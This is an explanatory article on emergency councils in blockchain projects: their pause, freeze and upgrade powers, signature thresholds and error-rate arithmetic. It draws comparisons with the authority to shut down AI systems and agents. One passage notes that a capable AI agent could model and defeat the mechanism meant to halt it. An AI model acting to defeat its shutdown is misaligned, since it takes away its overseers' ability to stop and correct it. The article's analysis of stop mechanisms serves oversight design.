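# Emergency councils in blockchain projects and what they suggest about AI shutdown authority

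## What emergency councils are and why blockchains have them

An emergency council is a small, named group of people who can intervene in a running blockchain system faster than its ordinary decision process allows. A blockchain is a record of accounts and transactions that many independent computers maintain together, checking each other's work so that no single operator can alter it. Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015, also runs programs, and many emergency councils guard programs on Ethereum or on networks attached to it. Each council member holds a cryptographic key, and the council acts when enough members sign with their keys. Depending on the project, the council can halt a system, block particular accounts or replace the code. Many projects call the group a security council and say they will later narrow or abolish its powers.

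### A lending contract that three people can pause

Suppose a program on Ethereum lends out ether, Ethereum's currency, that depositors have put in. Borrowers must provide collateral worth more than the loan, and the program sells the collateral if it loses too much value. The program holds $50 million, and no employee approves anything. Such a program is called a smart contract. It has its own balance and records, sits at an address on the blockchain, and runs as written whenever someone sends it a transaction. *Introduction to smart contracts*, a guide on ethereum.org, repeats Nick Szabo's comparison with a vending machine, in which the right money and selection always produce the snack. By default, nobody can delete a smart contract or reverse a transaction with it.

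Nobody can edit the code at that address either, even to fix a mistake. Developers who want to be able to make repairs build an upgradeable contract, usually in two parts. Users deal with a proxy, which holds the balances and the address of a second contract containing the lending rules. For each request, the proxy applies the rules at that address to its own records. Whoever controls the proxy can change the rules by pointing it to a different address. Depositors still see the same contract and balances, but the new rules may change the loan terms and where their ether can go.

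*A Large-Scale Exploratory Study on the Proxy Pattern in Ethereum* (2025) covers the 50 million smart contracts that existed by September 2022 and classifies 14.2% of them as proxies, though not every proxy allows its rules to change. The amount of money involved gives a better idea of the stakes. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) estimates that, among the 500 contracts with the most ether, those subject to an administrator's key hold about 2.5 million ether. That total includes any contract whose logs show a transfer of ownership, and some owners have only slight powers, so it probably overstates how much ether an administrator could redirect.

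If one person controls the lending contract, a thief can take it over by stealing one key. Projects therefore often give control to a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of its keyholders sign. Here the multisig has five keyholders and needs three signatures (3-of-5 for short), a common arrangement according to *Introduction to smart contracts*. The lending contract has a pause function that only the multisig's address can call. If one keyholder notices ether leaving too fast, they propose a pause. Two others check and sign, the multisig sends the call, and once the pause takes effect, every attempt to borrow or withdraw fails. Balances stay the same, and lending resumes when three keyholders sign again. A thief with two keys can't make the multisig act, and the council can still act if it loses two keys. However, a thief with three keys has the council's full powers, and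 if three keys are lost, nobody can pause the contract.

If the keyholders can also upgrade the contract, depositors risk more than a pause, because new code could send their ether anywhere. A timelock reduces that danger by enforcing a delay between approval and execution. With a seven-day timelock, a new version that three keyholders approve on Monday takes effect the following Monday, so depositors who dislike it have a week, called the exit window, to withdraw. The delay also holds up urgent repairs, as *Upgrading smart contracts*, another ethereum.org guide, acknowledges. A designer might therefore let a pause take effect at once and make only upgrades wait. But if the pause blocks withdrawals and can last as long as the timelock, the keyholders can stop depositors from withdrawing before an upgrade takes effect.

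The five keyholders often have a larger body behind them, called a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO). Its members, usually the holders of a token, vote on changes to the project. In the example, the DAO might set interest rates and elect the keyholders. *What is a DAO?*, also on ethereum.org, describes communities "without centralized leadership", but a few people can hold much of the voting power. Token holders can delegate their votes to representatives, and *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) found that across 52 DAOs, the largest delegate held a median of about 42% of delegated voting power. The ten largest held about 98%. In roughly two-thirds of the DAOs with an observable quorum (the minimum vote for a valid decision), the largest delegate could meet it alone, though that doesn't guarantee winning the vote. So whether a council overrides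 a DAO or answers to it, it may in practice be dealing with only a handful of people.

Some councils guard a whole chain, such as a rollup. A rollup is a blockchain that processes transactions itself and relies on another chain, usually Ethereum, to secure the results. According to Optimism (2026), the project behind one of the best-known rollups, a computer called a sequencer puts users' transactions in order. The rollup executes them, compresses them into batches and publishes the data to Ethereum, along with a short cryptographic commitment to the resulting balances. Code on Ethereum, called a proof system, checks the results so that Ethereum does not have to redo the work. Depending on the design, either challengers can dispute a false result or each result comes with a mathematical proof that the code verifies. A bug in the proof system could let someone withdraw ether they never had,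 which is the main accident a rollup's security council exists to deal with.

### Why systems without an owner keep an override

Ethereum had no emergency council when its first great emergency came. On June 17, 2016, Ethereum co-founder Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, announced that an attacker was draining The DAO, an investment fund that held about $150 million. The fund had a function for splitting off a member's share, and the attacker called it again before it had finished, collecting ether many times in one transaction. The fund's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the stolen ether for about another 27 days, which gave people time to argue. Buterin's announcement proposed blocking the ether from moving. Ethereum's developers went further and wrote a hard fork, a change to Ethereum's rules, that would move the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it.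 Wilcke (2016), in *To fork or not to fork*, wrote that "no decision is the right one" and that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single entity could make this one, so an online vote set the default in the main software, and each operator remained free to choose otherwise. The fork moved about 12 million ether on July 20, and Buterin (2016), in *Hard Fork Completed*, said roughly 85% of miners (the operators who then added blocks to the chain) were following it. The dissenters continued the old chain as Ethereum Classic, whose declaration of independence promises a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference".

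The rescue took 33 days and would probably have come far too late if The DAO's rules had let the attacker cash out at once. Within days of the theft, Bill Marino, a lawyer and computer scientist, argued in Hacking Distributed's *Smart Contract Escape Hatches* (2016) that better testing would help but errors would still get through, because contracts depend on each other in complicated ways and some faults lie in the design, where no check of the code will find them. Contract law has let people undo bad bargains since the Roman Republic, and Marino wanted programmers to build something similar into smart contracts beforehand, such as a switch that disables a faulty function or a pointer that swaps in a sound one.

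Speed is the stronger reason for giving the switch to a few people. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 and judged that an emergency mechanism could have applied in 601 of them, with losses of $9.6 billion. They could verify the timing of 52 interventions. Fixed groups of keyholders contained the damage in a median of about 30 minutes, and councils acting under a delegated mandate took 60 to 90 minutes. Votes took days to weeks. That range comes from only five votes, but it is hard to see how thousands of token holders could read a proposal and decide on it in half an hour.

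Even half an hour is too slow to stop some thefts. In a flash-loan attack, the thief borrows a large sum, uses it to exploit a contract and repays it, all in a single transaction. No group of people can interrupt that, but a council can protect the money the thief has not yet taken, which may be most of it or none.

Even projects that advertise their code as beyond anyone's control have adopted emergency powers for these reasons. Elem and Talmon cite a scan of 166 blockchain networks in which 16 had working functions for freezing funds and another 19 could have added them with fairly small changes.

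### The risk that comes with the power

Within a month of the theft, Hacking Distributed's *A Decentralized Escape Hatch for DAOs* (2016) advised against a k-of-n override like the one in the lending example. Keyholders might intervene for their own gain, or someone might coerce them or steal their keys. Good candidates might also refuse the job, since they might be liable for an unlawful contract they could have stopped but didn't. The post instead proposed holding every outgoing payment for a period such as 24 hours, during which an automatic check or a set share of participants could cancel it. This removes the small group but makes every honest user wait. In practice, however, keyholders or councils carried out 47 of the 52 interventions that Elem and Talmon timed.

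The power to limit damage is thus also a means of doing it, and this holds even if the council never acts. From the first day, a depositor in the lending contract has to reckon with three keyholders turning dishonest or three keys going astray. Elem and Talmon build this into a formula for the expected cost of an emergency design:

expected cost = C + Σ p × (T × D + B)

C is the cost to users of the power existing, whether or not anything goes wrong. The sum runs over the possible kinds of incident. For each, p is its probability, T is the time the design needs to contain it, D is the loss per unit of time, and B is the one-off disruption that the stop causes to everyone else.

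To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose the lending contract faces a 2% chance each year of an attack that drains $100,000 a minute. A multisig that pauses the contract after 30 minutes limits the loss to $3 million, or an expected $60,000 a year. If pausing takes a three-day vote, the attacker drains the whole $50 million, an expected loss of $1 million a year. If a pause is equally disruptive either way, the multisig is worth having as long as its existence costs users at most $940,000 a year more than the voting arrangement does.

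Everything then depends on C, which nobody can observe. Elem and Talmon estimate it from a project's market value, a discount for the design, and the tone of forum posts about interventions. Their estimate may capture how people feel about a council, but it is weak evidence of how likely the council is to steal from them.

### What there is to stop in an AI system

A deployed AI system is one that people are already using, and it has several parts that someone might stop. At the centre is a model, which consists of weights. These are numbers, often many billions of them, that the developer has adjusted through training until the model gives useful outputs. The weights do nothing until a computer runs an input through them to get an output. This process is called inference, and for the largest models it takes many specialised chips.

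The provider of a hosted model keeps the weights private and runs the model on servers it owns or rents. Users send requests through an app or a programming interface. Every request goes through the provider, so the provider can refuse it, close an account, slow the service or withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026 after a US government order. The developer of a downloadable model, often called an open-weight model, publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The developer can take the file down but has no control over the copies other people hold. In this respect, a downloaded model is like a smart contract without a pause function, except that there may be thousands of copies.

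AI agents also make shutdown harder. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) uses "agentic" for systems that can plan and carry out complex tasks with little human involvement, using tools such as file systems, browsers and outside services. Switching off the model prevents new decisions, but it does not end a program that the agent has already started on another company's server, and the agent's passwords keep working until someone revokes them.

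### Four questions about any power to stop

Perez, a professor of law at Bar-Ilan University, objects to the phrase "kill switch" because a switch is only a device, while stopping something is a practice that people have to organise. Perez asks four questions about any such practice: what can anyone stop, who may do it, what evidence justifies it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. The simplest case is the red button beside an escalator, which anyone may press. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. This was a missed stop, one that came too late. The opposite failure is a wrongful stop, which on an escalator can injure riders.

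The lending contract's code specifies the answers to two of the questions. A pause stops borrowing and withdrawals but cannot bring back ether that has left, and any three of the five keyholders may order it. (Elem and Talmon classify interventions by these same two dimensions, scope and authority.) The code contains nothing about evidence or knowledge, so three valid signatures are enough, with or without a reason. The keyholders have to decide for themselves whether one alert from a security firm justifies a pause, or whether to believe the borrower who insists that the odd-looking withdrawals are legitimate.

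The rules for stopping AI systems are much less developed. Perez surveyed forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, and when operation may resume.

Blockchain emergency councils are worth comparing with AI shutdown authority because both address the same basic problem, that harm can happen faster than the ordinary procedure can respond, and whoever can stop a system quickly can also stop it wrongly. Blockchain projects have had to state publicly who may act and how many must agree, the chain records each on-chain use of these powers, and thefts have tested the arrangements with real money for ten years. Perez stresses, however, that a sufficiently capable AI agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat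 it, while a smart contract does not resist a pause.

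## The powers a council can hold: pausing, freezing and upgrading

The keyholders in the lending example could pause the contract and perhaps replace its rules. Real councils hold very different combinations of powers, even when they share a name. The security council of Arbitrum, a large rollup project, can rewrite a whole chain, while the security council of ENS, a naming service on Ethereum, can only cancel proposals.

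### Scope and authority

Elem and Talmon classify emergency powers by how much of a system they affect and by who can trigger them. They distinguish five scopes, from the broadest to the narrowest:

- Network: the whole chain. BNB Chain's operators halted it in October 2022 during a $570 million attack on its bridge, the code that moves assets to and from other chains.
- Asset: one token, wherever people hold it. Tether, which issues the dollar-backed token USDT, froze $182 million of it in a case involving PDVSA, Venezuela's state oil company.
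- Protocol: one application. The Protocol Guardians of Aave, a lending application, can pause all of it.
- Module: one feature of an application. In March 2023 MakerDAO, which issues the stablecoin DAI, voted to pause a facility for exchanging DAI and another dollar token, USDC.
- Account: particular addresses. A recovery operation on the Flow blockchain in December 2025 targeted 1,060 of them.

At each scope, the authority can take three forms. A signer set is a fixed group of keyholders. A delegated body is a council that acts under a mandate and often must report afterwards. In a governance process, token holders vote or the chain's operators agree on a change. Elem and Talmon compare these forms to oligarchy, representative democracy and direct democracy, and they give real examples of all fifteen combinations of scope and form.

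Some of the categories overlap. Tether's blocked addresses appear under both the asset and the account scope, and a signer set can run the same multisig code as a delegated body, since only the written mandate distinguishes them. The classification also leaves out what the council does and for how long. A 12-hour halt and a permanent rewrite of the same application have the same scope, though depositors would be unlikely to treat them alike.

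In Elem and Talmon's data, interventions on accounts and modules contained attacks about as well as interventions on whole protocols or networks, and were slightly faster at the median. This is some evidence for giving councils narrow powers. However, a council can only use a narrow power when it knows which account or feature is at fault, so the narrow interventions may have been used in easier cases.

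### Pausing

Users of OP Mainnet, Optimism's main rollup, have ether and tokens in contracts on Ethereum, and two bodies can pause withdrawals from those contracts. The security council can do so with 10 of 13 signatures, according to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet*. (L2BEAT, a research group that monitors rollups, has had seats on the councils of both Optimism and Arbitrum, so it knows them well but is not a detached observer.) The Optimism Foundation can also do so, through a single account that L2BEAT lists as the "pause deputy".

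To pause withdrawals after seeing a suspicious one, the deputy signs an authorisation and sends it to a small contract that the council has attached to its own account. Optimism's *Deputy Pause Module* specifies that this contract must accept authorisations only from the deputy and must do nothing except trigger the pause. The council's account then calls the pause function of a contract named SuperchainConfig, which the withdrawal contracts check before they release money. Depending on the authorisation, withdrawals stop on one chain or on every chain that shares SuperchainConfig.

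Under Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, only the council can lift the deputy's pause, and it can also dismiss the deputy. If the council does nothing, the pause expires after three months. A deputy could extend this to six months by pausing one chain and then pausing all of them just before the first pause expires. After that, nobody can pause again until the council resets the mechanism.

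The time limit restricts the deputy much more than the council, because the council can reset the clock even while a pause is running. Ten council members could therefore keep withdrawals closed indefinitely. The same ten can also change which results the proof system accepts, and according to Optimism's specification, they could in theory let invalid withdrawals through.

### Freezing

Freezing an account requires a list of blocked addresses and code that checks the list. For a token like USDT, the token's contract contains both. When the issuer's keyholders add an address to the list, transfers from that address fail until the issuer removes it, while other holders can still transfer their tokens.

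Freezing addresses across a whole chain requires the computers that process transactions to check a list of blocked addresses. Elem and Talmon describe two ways to supply that list. BNB Chain wrote the addresses into its software after the 2022 attack. After thieves took funds from the exchange Cetus in May 2025, the Sui blockchain used a list that operators could load as a setting while the software ran. Operators can undo either kind of freeze by removing the entries. On May 6, 2026, after a vote by its validators (the operators who confirm transactions), the payments blockchain Stellar added a similar power to freeze individual ledger entries through its network configuration.

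A freeze holds money in place without returning it to anyone. On Sui, $162 million stayed frozen until a separate vote authorised its recovery, with 90.9% of the tokens staked by validators and their backers in favour. A freeze also requires better evidence than a pause, which only requires knowing that something is wrong with a contract. Whoever freezes an account has to identify the right one before its owner moves the money.

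### Upgrading

Arbitrum One, Arbitrum's main rollup, has a fast route and a slow route for changing its code, and both end at a contract called UpgradeExecutor. According to Trail of Bits' *Offchain Labs Upgrade Executor* (2025), this contract carries out protocol upgrades, parameter changes and other actions when Arbitrum's DAO or its security council instructs it to.

*The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* allows 9 of the council's 12 members to carry out any software upgrade without delay in an emergency. In October 2025, for example, a fault in how Arbitrum charged for computation might have led computers on the network to disagree about the state of the chain. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2025), Arbitrum contributors prepared a transaction that changed one setting, the maximum depth of a program's working memory, to 22,000. At least nine members had to sign,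 and their multisigs then sent the change to two chains, Arbitrum One and Arbitrum Nova.

On the slow route, which is for routine changes, the council still needs nine signatures. It can skip the DAO's vote but not the waiting periods that follow a vote. According to L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One*, these total about 17 days: 8 days in a timelock on Arbitrum, 6 days and 8 hours while a message passes to Ethereum, and 3 days in a second timelock there. In its risk rating, L2BEAT counts only 10 days as the exit window for users, because it includes just the two timelocks and subtracts a day that a user may need to force a transaction through.

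The DAO can reverse an upgrade by passing another one. It can also vote to curtail or abolish the council, but under the constitution such a vote usually takes 42 days or more from first poll to execution. During the waiting periods the council can cancel the DAO's upgrade or rush through one of its own, so L2BEAT concludes that the DAO cannot in practice override nine determined members. However, four members can prevent a cancellation by not signing, and nobody can tell whether they objected or were away. L2BEAT's *Security Councils in Practice* (2026) counts this blocking power as a strength of the design, since voters need to elect only a minority they trust.

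A proposal for an urgent fix can also reveal the bug to an attacker before enough members have signed it. Taiko, a smaller rollup, therefore encrypts its emergency proposals until they take effect. Each of its nine council members can decrypt a proposal with a key registered beforehand, and seven must approve it. L2BEAT approves of the idea but finds that Taiko's limited tools make the encrypted proposals hard for members to check.

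### Why upgrade power contains the others

Three keyholders who can upgrade the lending contract can do more than take the ether. They can pause the contract by installing a version in which every withdrawal fails, or freeze a single borrower by installing one that refuses that borrower. They can also install a version that makes them keyholders for life. They don't need a separate permission for any of these.

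L2BEAT lists the Arbitrum council's April 2026 freeze, in a case involving the project KelpDAO, as an emergency upgrade. The council has no ordinary way to cancel payments from the DAO's treasury, but L2BEAT points out that the council can override them by upgrading the underlying contracts.

A flaw that Arbitrum's council dealt with in May 2026 shows how far a council's powers can extend. According to *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), anyone could have made Arbitrum's bridge give up the role through which the DAO's decisions reach Ethereum. The DAO could not then have carried out its constitutional votes. The council could have restored the role, but the same access would presumably also let it remove the role.

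Arbitrum's constitution allows emergency actions only in a true security emergency and requires the council to publish a full report afterwards. The contracts check only the signatures, so compliance with these rules depends on the members and the voters who elect them. A council can use its upgrade power to rewrite the contracts it controls, but not to retrieve ether that has already left them.

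A separate pause is still useful because an upgrade takes time to write and check. L2BEAT reports that actions by Arbitrum's council take at least 24 hours on average, because the members verify the code themselves. That is much slower than the 60 to 90 minutes that Elem and Talmon found for councils acting under a mandate. The most likely explanation is that L2BEAT's average includes carefully reviewed upgrades, whereas Elem and Talmon timed responses to attacks. L2BEAT recommends giving the power to pause to the rollup's operator or a deputy and keeping the council for upgrades.

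### How other projects divide the powers

Optimism requires both its security council and the Optimism Foundation to sign every upgrade. Upgrades take effect as soon as both have signed, so users have no exit window, even for routine changes. Optimism's DAO has a week to veto a routine upgrade, but no smart contract enforces the veto.

ZKsync, another rollup project, divides its powers among more bodies. Its "freezes" are really pauses, since they stop the whole protocol or parts of it. Under the ZKsync Association's *Schedule 3*, three of the eight security council members can order a "soft freeze" of 12 hours, and six can order a "hard freeze" of seven days. Six can also lift either one early. An emergency upgrade to the code needs approval from six council members, five of the eight "Guardians" and three signers from the ZKsync Foundation. Once the council has used both freezes, it cannot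 order another until such an upgrade passes, so on its own it can keep the protocol shut for at most seven and a half days.

ZKsync's token holders vote first on ordinary upgrades. The Guardians then have three days to object, or seven if two of them ask for more time. If they don't object, four council members can approve the upgrade. If the council doesn't act within 30 days, five Guardians can approve the upgrade instead, so the council cannot block it just by staying silent.

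ZKsync uses emergency upgrades for preventive patches as well as for responding to attacks. In August 2026 the ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed renaming these upgrades "instant upgrades" and labelling each one as a preventive patch or a response to a live incident. The proposal left the powers and thresholds unchanged.

Lido, which pools people's ether to earn rewards for helping secure Ethereum, lets committees pause parts of its system but not rewrite them. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* describes a 3-of-5 multisig that can halt the bridges carrying wstETH, one of Lido's tokens, to other chains. It can also pause Easy Track, Lido's shortcut for routine decisions. According to Lido's *Protocol levers*, only a DAO vote can change the core contracts. Lido also has a pause button called GateSeal that works only once and expires if unused.

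Two financial applications, Aave and Curve, have emergency bodies with narrower powers than those of the rollups. Elem and Talmon classify Aave's Guardians as a delegated body that can pause the application, and note that Aave can also pause a single pool or asset. The Emergency DAO at Curve, a token exchange, has authority only over the rewards Curve pays out and the reserves that keep its stablecoin near a dollar.

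ENS's council has the least power of all, since it can only cancel proposals that are waiting in a timelock. According to ENS DAO's *Security Council*, it cannot propose, amend or initiate anything. The DAO created the council because few people vote compared with the size of the treasury, which would make it easier for an attacker to pass a proposal to empty the treasury. In July 2026 ENS DAO put forward a ballot for a successor council of eight with the same limit.

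| Body | Signatures required | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrum council, emergency | 9 of 12 | Any upgrade, at once |
| Arbitrum council, routine | 9 of 12 | Any upgrade, after about 17 days |
| Optimism deputy | 1 account | Pause withdrawals for 3 months, or 6 with two linked pauses |
| Optimism council | 10 of 13 | Start, lift or renew a pause |
| Optimism council and Foundation | 10 of 13, plus the Foundation | Any upgrade, at once |
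| ZKsync council, soft freeze | 3 of 8 | Pause for 12 hours |
| ZKsync council, hard freeze | 6 of 8 | Pause for 7 days |
| ZKsync council, Guardians and Foundation | 6 of 8, 5 of 8 and 3 | Emergency upgrade |
| Lido Emergency Brakes | 3 of 5 | Halt wstETH bridges and Easy Track |
| ENS council (July 2026 ballot) | 5 of 8 | Cancel a proposal during its timelock |

### What the limits prevent and what they cost

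Several of these projects make it easier to pause than to upgrade. ZKsync needs three council signatures for a short pause, against 14 across three bodies for an emergency upgrade. The rollup Scroll, before its team dissolved the council, needed 3 of 12 members to pause and 9 of 12 to upgrade. A low threshold reduces the risk of a missed stop, since three people are easier to reach at night than nine, but it raises the risk of a wrongful stop, because three mistaken members or three stolen keys are enough. ZKsync limits the harm from a wrongful stop by making the easy pause short. When the ZKsync Security Council (2026) proposed shrinking from 12 members to 8 in April, it scaled down its other thresholds but kept the short-pause threshold at three, so that a minimum number of people would always have to agree.

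Automatic expiry protects users if keyholders neglect to lift a pause, or can't lift it because too many of them have lost their keys. It also makes it safer to let an outsider pause the protocol. L2BEAT's "Stage 1" rating requires that nobody can steal users' funds or freeze them indefinitely without the council's approval, and a deputy's pause meets that condition only because it expires. But the emergency may outlast the pause. If ZKsync's three bodies can't agree on a fix within seven and a half days, the protocol reopens with the bug still in it. Optimism's three-month limit leaves much more time for repairs, but a wrongful pause could also lock up withdrawals for much longer if the council failed to respond.

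Expiry alone would not stop someone from starting a new pause each time one ran out. A single-use pause like Lido's prevents this. Optimism's deputy faces nearly the same limit, because the mechanism stays locked after a pause expires until the council resets it. But a false alarm uses up the protection, so an attacker who could provoke one might then strike before anyone restored it.

A council with only a veto, like ENS's, can't steal the treasury or rewrite the code, even if a thief gets every key. It also can't stop someone from using a bug to take money without a vote. A veto can still do harm, because whoever controls it can block every proposal, including one to remove them. ENS DAO foresaw this when it set up its first council, so it allowed anyone to strip the council of its role after two years. ZKsync's Guardians can also veto a proposal to remove them. Under ZKsync Association's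 *Schedule 4*, they must publish a justification within 48 hours of any veto, but the decision to veto is at their sole discretion.

Optimism goes furthest in separating the power to start a pause from the power to end it. One person, the deputy, can stop withdrawals in a single transaction, but reopening them before the pause expires takes ten people. A thief who stole the deputy's key could therefore stop withdrawals but could not lift a pause during a theft, and the council could dismiss the deputy. ZKsync has a similar separation within one council, where three members can start a short pause but lifting it early takes six. Under both designs, correcting a wrongful pause takes longer than starting one.

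## Who sits on a council and how many must sign

ZKsync lets three of its eight council members close the protocol for 12 hours but requires six to close it for a week. Basic probability shows why the same eight people might need two thresholds, though the reasoning also depends on whether members are likely to fail separately or together.

### The two error rates

Suppose k of a council's n members must sign to order a stop, and each member has failed with probability p, independently of the others. A failed member signs what they should reject and doesn't sign what they should approve, perhaps because a thief has their key, or because they are dishonest or have misunderstood the situation. If at least k members have failed, they can order a wrongful stop. If more than n − k have failed, fewer than k sound members remain, so an emergency would lead to a missed stop.

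The chance that one particular group of i members has failed while everyone else is sound is p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i). There are C(n, i) such groups, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Adding up the cases gives both error rates:

P(wrongful stop) = Σ C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i), for i from k to n

P(missed stop) = the same sum, for i from n − k + 1 to n

With p at 10%, the 3-of-5 lending contract has about a 0.86% chance of a wrongful stop. There are ten possible groups of three, and the probability that only the members of a given group fail is 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081%, for a total of 0.81%. Four or five failures add another 0.05%. The chance of a missed stop is the same, because three failures leave only two sound members, one fewer than the contract requires.

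The 10% figure comes from Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, a post on when rollups should reduce their councils' powers. Buterin works out the figures for 4-of-7 and 6-of-8, and the same formulas give the other rows here:

| Threshold | Wrongful stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1-of-8 | 57% | 0.000001% |
| 2-of-8 | 18.7% | 0.00007% |
| 3-of-8 | 3.8% | 0.0023% |
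| 4-of-7 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| 6-of-8 | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
| 9-of-12 | 0.00002% | 2.6% |

These are the chances that enough members have failed, not the chances of an accident in a given year. A wrongful stop happens only if someone also tries to order one, and a missed stop only if there is also an emergency.

The rows for 3-of-8 and 6-of-8 are mirror images. Three signatures are better if a wrongful action would do less harm than a missed one, after allowing for how often the occasion for each arises, and six are better if it would do more. Pauses and upgrades therefore need different thresholds. A needless 12-hour pause annoys users, but failing to pause during a theft can lose their deposits, so a pause should have a low threshold. An upgrade should have a high one because a wrongful upgrade can take everything.

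According to ENS DAO, its first council needed four of eight signatures to cancel a proposal, and the ballot for its successor specified five. If each member independently has a 10% chance of judging a proposal wrongly, that change lowers the chance of cancelling a proposal wrongly from 0.50% to 0.04%, but raises the chance of failing to cancel one that should be stopped from 0.04% to 0.50%.

Lewellen, who sits on Arbitrum's council and co-wrote a guide to such councils for the security firm OpenZeppelin, suggests a simple majority for pauses and a higher threshold for upgrades. Buterin would let any single member delay withdrawals for a week or two while the others collect six signatures. His own assumption implies a 57% chance that at least one of the eight members has failed, so the designers should expect somebody to misuse this power. It would still be worth having if a delay did little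 harm and the same member couldn't keep renewing it.

### How good is the 10% figure?

Buterin chose 10% for illustration, and L2BEAT's explainer notes that such probabilities are subjective. Using a single probability also assumes that a member is as likely to be dishonest as asleep, which is rarely true. If each member had a 30% chance of being unreachable during a sudden attack, a council that needs 6 of 8 signatures would fail to act about 45% of the time, while a pause that needs only 3 of 8 would fail about 1% of the time.

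This also affects how large a council should be. With p at 10% and a 75% threshold, adding members reduces both errors. A 3-of-4 council has a 0.37% chance of a wrongful action and a 5.2% chance of a missed one, and both chances are lower for the 6-of-8 and 9-of-12 councils in the table. But with 30% of members unavailable, the 9-of-12 council misses 51% of emergencies, more than the 6-of-8 council does. If a council needs three-quarters of its members and more than a quarter are usually unavailable, adding people who are unavailable just as often makes it less likely to act.

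Projects can at least measure members' availability. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports Arbitrum's DAO, runs fire drills and asks in its guidance for members who are willing to wake at 3 a.m. for one. Optimism's new members rehearsed before they joined in early 2026, according to L2BEAT's *Governance Review 85* (2026). Optimism also uses LivenessGuard, which Lewellen's guide describes as a way to remove inactive members while keeping the threshold at 75%. But drills are little help in judging whether a member would sign something they shouldn't, so the evidence for the wrongful-stop column is much weaker than it could be for the missed-stop column.

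### Members who fail together

The formulas also assume that members fail independently. Buterin calls this assumption unrealistic, since members could collude, or someone could coerce them or hack them all in the same way. Members who work for the same employer may follow the same instructions. A court order can apply to every member in one country, and a flaw in one brand of signing device can expose everyone who uses it. Members who face the same lawsuit may all follow their lawyers' advice not to sign.

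Suppose m members of a k-of-n council are insiders, meaning they share an employer or something else that could make them all fail at once. The insiders can act alone if m is at least k, and they can block any action if m is at least n − k + 1. On a 6-of-8 council, six insiders can therefore act alone, and three can block any action.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the insiders on a 6-of-8 council always fail together, with a probability of 10%, and the others still fail independently at the same rate:

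| Insiders who fail together | Wrongful stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0023% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 0.09% | 10.8% |
| 5 | 2.7% | 10.1% |
| 6 | 10% | 10% |

With six insiders, the council is as reliable as one person with one key. The row for five insiders is more worrying because many people would accept such a council. Buterin's condition for a proper council is that enough members to block a decision, here three, come from outside the main organisation. A council with five insiders meets that condition, and the insiders can't act alone. But they need only one outsider to fail with them, so a wrongful action is more than a thousand times as likely as it would be with eight independent members. The five insiders can also block any decision, and a 6-of-8 council would need six outsiders to prevent that.

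### L2BEAT's rules

The most influential rules on membership come from L2BEAT, because rollups want its "Stage 1" rating. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* requires a council of at least eight participants, at least 75% of whom must sign to approve an action. The project must disclose who the members are, but pseudonyms are allowed. Members must also be "decentralized and diverse enough, possibly coming from different companies and jurisdictions". The framework sets no minimum number of outsiders.

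L2BEAT instead counts an organisation that holds several keys as one participant, then works out the smallest number of participants who could reach the threshold. Suppose a company holds three of the eight keys on a 6-of-8 council. L2BEAT would count six participants, and the company could reach six signatures with three of the others. L2BEAT would therefore treat the council as 4-of-6, or 67%, which fails on both size and threshold. This rule is stricter than Buterin's condition, since a company gains nothing by adding more of its employees to the council, but it applies only to members who formally belong to the same organisation.

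The 75% threshold is partly meant to balance power between the council and the rollup's proof system, which the council can overrule. L2BEAT's *Stages update*, from January 2025, explains that a threshold of 75% or more leaves at least "half" of the power with the proof system. A 75% threshold is also halfway between a bare majority and unanimity. It is a sensible compromise, but the arithmetic doesn't show that 75% is best, because the best threshold depends on how far you trust the proof system and the council members.

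A higher threshold can be less safe when the council needs to act, because fewer members can block it. *Stages update* describes how this could have happened at OP Mainnet. The Optimism Foundation could switch off the public proof system and propose results itself, and ten of the council's 13 members could reverse a false result within seven days. A dishonest foundation could therefore have stolen everything in the bridge by bribing four members to stay silent. If the council had needed all 13 signatures, one bribe would have been enough. L2BEAT responded by tightening its Stage 1 condition so that, bugs aside, theft or an indefinite freeze must now be possible only if at least 75% of the council fails.

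Some projects met the new standard by giving a small part of the council the power to rescue users. On Starknet, another rollup, any three of the 12 council members can take over the operator's job of proving results if the operator fails or censors users, so ten would have to refuse before users were stuck. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, L2BEAT doubts that this would work in practice. The three members would need serious computing infrastructure to do the job, and nobody has specified how a censored user would contact the council.

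L2BEAT's rules have changed at least one large council. Until 2024, Arbitrum's council could make routine changes with seven of 12 signatures. L2BEAT's *Constitutional AIP* proposed a change that would let Arbitrum keep its Stage 1 rating, and OpenZeppelin's *AIP Security Council Improvement Proposal* describes it as a move to nine of 12. With p at 10%, requiring nine signatures cuts the chance of a wrongful action from 0.005% to 0.00002% and raises the chance of a missed one from 0.05% to 2.6%. That trade is reasonable for routine changes because the DAO can pass them itself if the council doesn't, but L2BEAT wrote both the standard and the proposal to meet it.

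### Electing a council

Arbitrum's token holders have elected their council every six months, six seats at a time. The Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Elections 101* describes a 67-day process. Candidates have a week to register and another week to win votes representing 0.2% of all tokens eligible to vote. The foundation then spends two weeks checking that they meet legal and other requirements, and it can exclude anyone only by acting publicly on the blockchain. The final vote lasts three weeks. The winners take office 18 days later, partly so that users who distrust them can withdraw their funds first.

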